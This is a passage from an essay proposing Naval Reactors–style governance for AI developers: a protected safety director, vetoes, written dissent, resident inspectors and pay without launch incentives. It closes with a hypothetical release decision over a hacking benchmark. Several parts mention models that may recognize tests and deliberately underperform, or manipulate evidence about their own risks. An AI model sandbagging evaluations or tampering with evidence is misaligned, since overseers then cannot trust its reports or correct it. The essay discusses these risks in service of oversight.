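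Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, and Amodei suggested that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. A waiting period gives people time to find a problem, but someone must be able to extend it if they find one.

### A safety director who is hard to dismiss

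An AI developer's board could give its safety director a fixed term, perhaps five years. The Navy's eight-year term might be too long in a field where methods change so fast, while a one-year term would have her seeking reappointment during almost every major release. A fixed term might keep an incompetent director in office, so the board would need a way to remove her for serious failings.

The director of Naval Reactors can be dismissed only if two secretaries agree. To copy this rule, a company would need a second body, which most don't have. Anthropic could require both its board and its Trust to agree. They would not be fully independent of each other, because the Trust elects most of the board, but the two secretaries aren't either. The rule would at least stop a chief executive from quietly moving the director to another job.

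Caputo proposed a related arrangement, in which safety teams would report directly to the board. The board would ratify appointments to the teams, and their members would be protected against removal. He took the idea from government bodies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. He admitted that the arrangement would slow the company down and use resources that could go into products.

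A safety director who reports to a board and relies on it for protection can't be much more powerful than the board is. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were gone. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they also needed employees and investors to accept the decision.

She would also need a veto over each of the three permissions and the power to set the test limits and grant exceptions. The GovAI researchers suggested a less demanding step, requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level (GovAI). That would make directors share responsibility, though they might know much less about the model than the staff asking for their approval.

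Using the veto could disrupt the company. The essay *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* describes how a pause can leave managers finding work for idle teams when they should be thinking about the danger, make employees worry about their jobs, and lead researchers who disagree to leave for a less careful rival. Anthropic dealt with part of this during its six-week delay by moving technical staff to safety and security projects. It's unclear whether that would work for a year.

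### Names, signatures and dissent

Naming one person responsible for each decision takes almost no effort. A developer would name who wrote a release proposal and who is responsible for each test and safeguard it relies on. But AI researchers change companies often, so the developer would need to keep a written record of the reasons for their decisions. Like Naval Reactors, it would also need to treat honest mistakes leniently.

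Written concurrence would change Anthropic's process more. Its experts draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues, and the criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. The board and the Trust normally receive it only after those two have decided. Under the naval rule, the heads of the affected teams would have to agree before the decision, and the director would see any dissent alongside the proposal. Anthropic already shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if an objection disappeared.

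These signatures take time. If a model has six months before competitors catch up, a two-week review uses about 8 percent of that period. That would be excessive for a minor update, so the director would need to define which changes are large enough to require a full review.

### Experts, inspectors and pay

AI companies have plenty of technically trained leaders, but they have more trouble finding people who understand the models and don't profit from releasing them. In October 2026, Anthropic's Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). A physicist has experience judging uncertain evidence, though not necessarily evidence about AI. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official (The Standard, *Who controls powerful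 AI?*, 2026).

A developer could require its safety director to have experience training or testing large models, and could give board members a serious course in the subject. The experience requirement would shrink the pool of candidates. It could also fill the safety office with people who learned the same assumptions at the same few companies, which is a risk at Naval Reactors too.

Resident inspectors would be safety office staff who work beside the training teams and report only to the director. Training runs continue day and night, so an inspector on the night shift would need the power to stop one without first contacting an executive. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help, but they wouldn't be a substitute for inspectors who can stop a run.

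Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for problems. AI could read far more than any inspector. But Anthropic warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence about their own risks, so human inspectors would still need to check some of the original records. The inspectors would cost little compared with the computers they monitored. Some staff would probably resent them, as the operators at Peach Bottom resented the engineers from General Electric.

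Pay may be the most difficult practice to copy. Kaplan had about 242 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, including certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. That would still leave Kaplan about 48 million shares. A shareholder who plans to give shares away also has a reason to want a high share price, because it increases the gift.

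A developer could remove its safety office's financial incentive to launch by paying the staff salaries but no shares or release bonuses. Caputo suggested setting aside money for safety teams so that their funding didn't depend on the company's growth. If the office had 380 people, as Naval Reactors' headquarters did in 2003, and each cost $1 million a year, funding it for eight years would cost about $3 billion. A company of Anthropic's size could probably afford that, but some of the best candidates would have to turn down much more money elsewhere.

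### What the board could take back

thezvi pointed out that outsiders mainly have to trust Anthropic, because it can revise its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Most of the naval practices would be just as easy for a company to reverse, although it could make some of them more durable.

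| Practice | How the company could end it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term and two-party dismissal | The board changes the rule or pays the director to leave | A corporate charter that the board can't amend without the second body's consent |
| Veto | The board rewrites the safety policy | The same protection in the charter |
| Named accountability | Managers stop recording names | Regular checks by auditors |
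| Written concurrence and dissent | Managers require fewer signatures | A right for employees to send dissents to the board |
| Technically trained leaders | The board waives the qualification | A requirement in the charter |
| Resident inspectors | The board cuts their budget or their access | A separate fund for the safety office |
| Pay without launch incentives | The board changes future pay | Long contracts |

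Even a charter gives less protection than the law behind Naval Reactors, because the company's directors, shareholders and trustees could agree to change it.

### A score of 23 percent

Suppose a developer has adopted all these practices. Before training a new model, the team submits a safety case, and the director approves the run on two conditions. The model must have no internet connection, and the team must stop if an early version completes more than 15 percent of a set of hacking tasks. One night an early version reaches 17 percent. The inspector on duty stops the run. The director lets it resume two days later, after the team has strengthened its monitoring and she has approved a new stopping point.

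The limit for release is 20 percent of tasks completed. The finished model completes 92 of 400, or 23 percent, and a rival plans to launch in nine days. The product manager proposes releasing the model anyway, arguing that the result is too close to the limit to matter. He has a point, because with only 400 tasks, chance could account for the difference. The true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 27 percent.

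The head of testing refuses to sign. She has noticed that the model sometimes appears to recognize a test, so it may be deliberately underperforming and the true figure could be even higher. She and the product manager can't agree, so she writes a dissent, which the director reads with the proposal. Under the company's rules, the people who want to release the model must show that it is below the limit. They haven't, so the director refuses to approve the release.

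She also orders 1,600 more tasks. Until the results arrive, only a small group of employees may use the model, with no access to outside systems. Three weeks later, with the rival's product already on sale, the model has succeeded at 22 percent of all 2,000 tasks. The margin of error is now less than 2 percentage points, so the model is very probably above the limit.

The team adds a filter that blocks hacking requests, and the score falls to 6 percent. The head of testing spends a week trying to get around the filter and fails. She withdraws her objection to a release with the filter in place, but repeats in writing that the model may be recognizing tests. The director approves the release and becomes responsible for that remaining risk.

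During those weeks, the chief executive couldn't have granted an exception himself, and dismissing her would have needed both the board and a second body. But he could have asked the board to take away her power over the limits and raise the limit to 25 percent. Unless the charter protected her power, the directors could have agreed that afternoon. The naval practices would have ensured only that they did it openly, with the dissent in front of them.

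### Whether anyone knows enough to refuse

The example was easy in one respect, because the company had already decided that 20 percent was the right limit. A reactor engineer can usually calculate how much pressure a pipe will withstand and add a margin. She also knows the main ways the pipe can fail, and the design may stay the same for decades. AI developers have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster, and they may be selling the next model by the time they understand the current one.

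Anthropic's documents support this objection. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and may suddenly develop dangerous abilities as they grow. Models that recognize a test may behave better during it, a problem naval inspectors don't face with reactor equipment.

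If the standards are this poor, a powerful safety director could do harm by blocking useful models over meaningless scores while approving a dangerous one that had learned to pass the tests. Strict limits can also discourage people from checking whether they have crossed one. According to the GovAI researchers, this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

One reply is that a director can refuse because evidence is missing. She doesn't need to know the probability of disaster to notice that nobody has tested a new version, that half the monitoring logs are gone, or that the safety case relies on tests of a weaker model. Rickover also had authority before experts agreed on how to cool a submarine reactor, and his power to demand tests helped his office develop its standards later.

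That is a good reason to create the office before the science is ready. But Rickover had well-established physics, a prototype to test and no American competitor. A safety director at an AI developer would have to develop standards faster, with less theory and more pressure to approve.

The reply also works only when the team could produce the missing evidence. If the director asks for 1,600 more tasks, the team knows what to do. If she asks for proof that the model has no hidden abilities, nobody may be able to provide it for this model or the next three. She would then have to refuse every advanced model or accept some danger she can't measure. She can explain that danger better than most people, but she can't work out from her technical training how much of it the public should have to accept.
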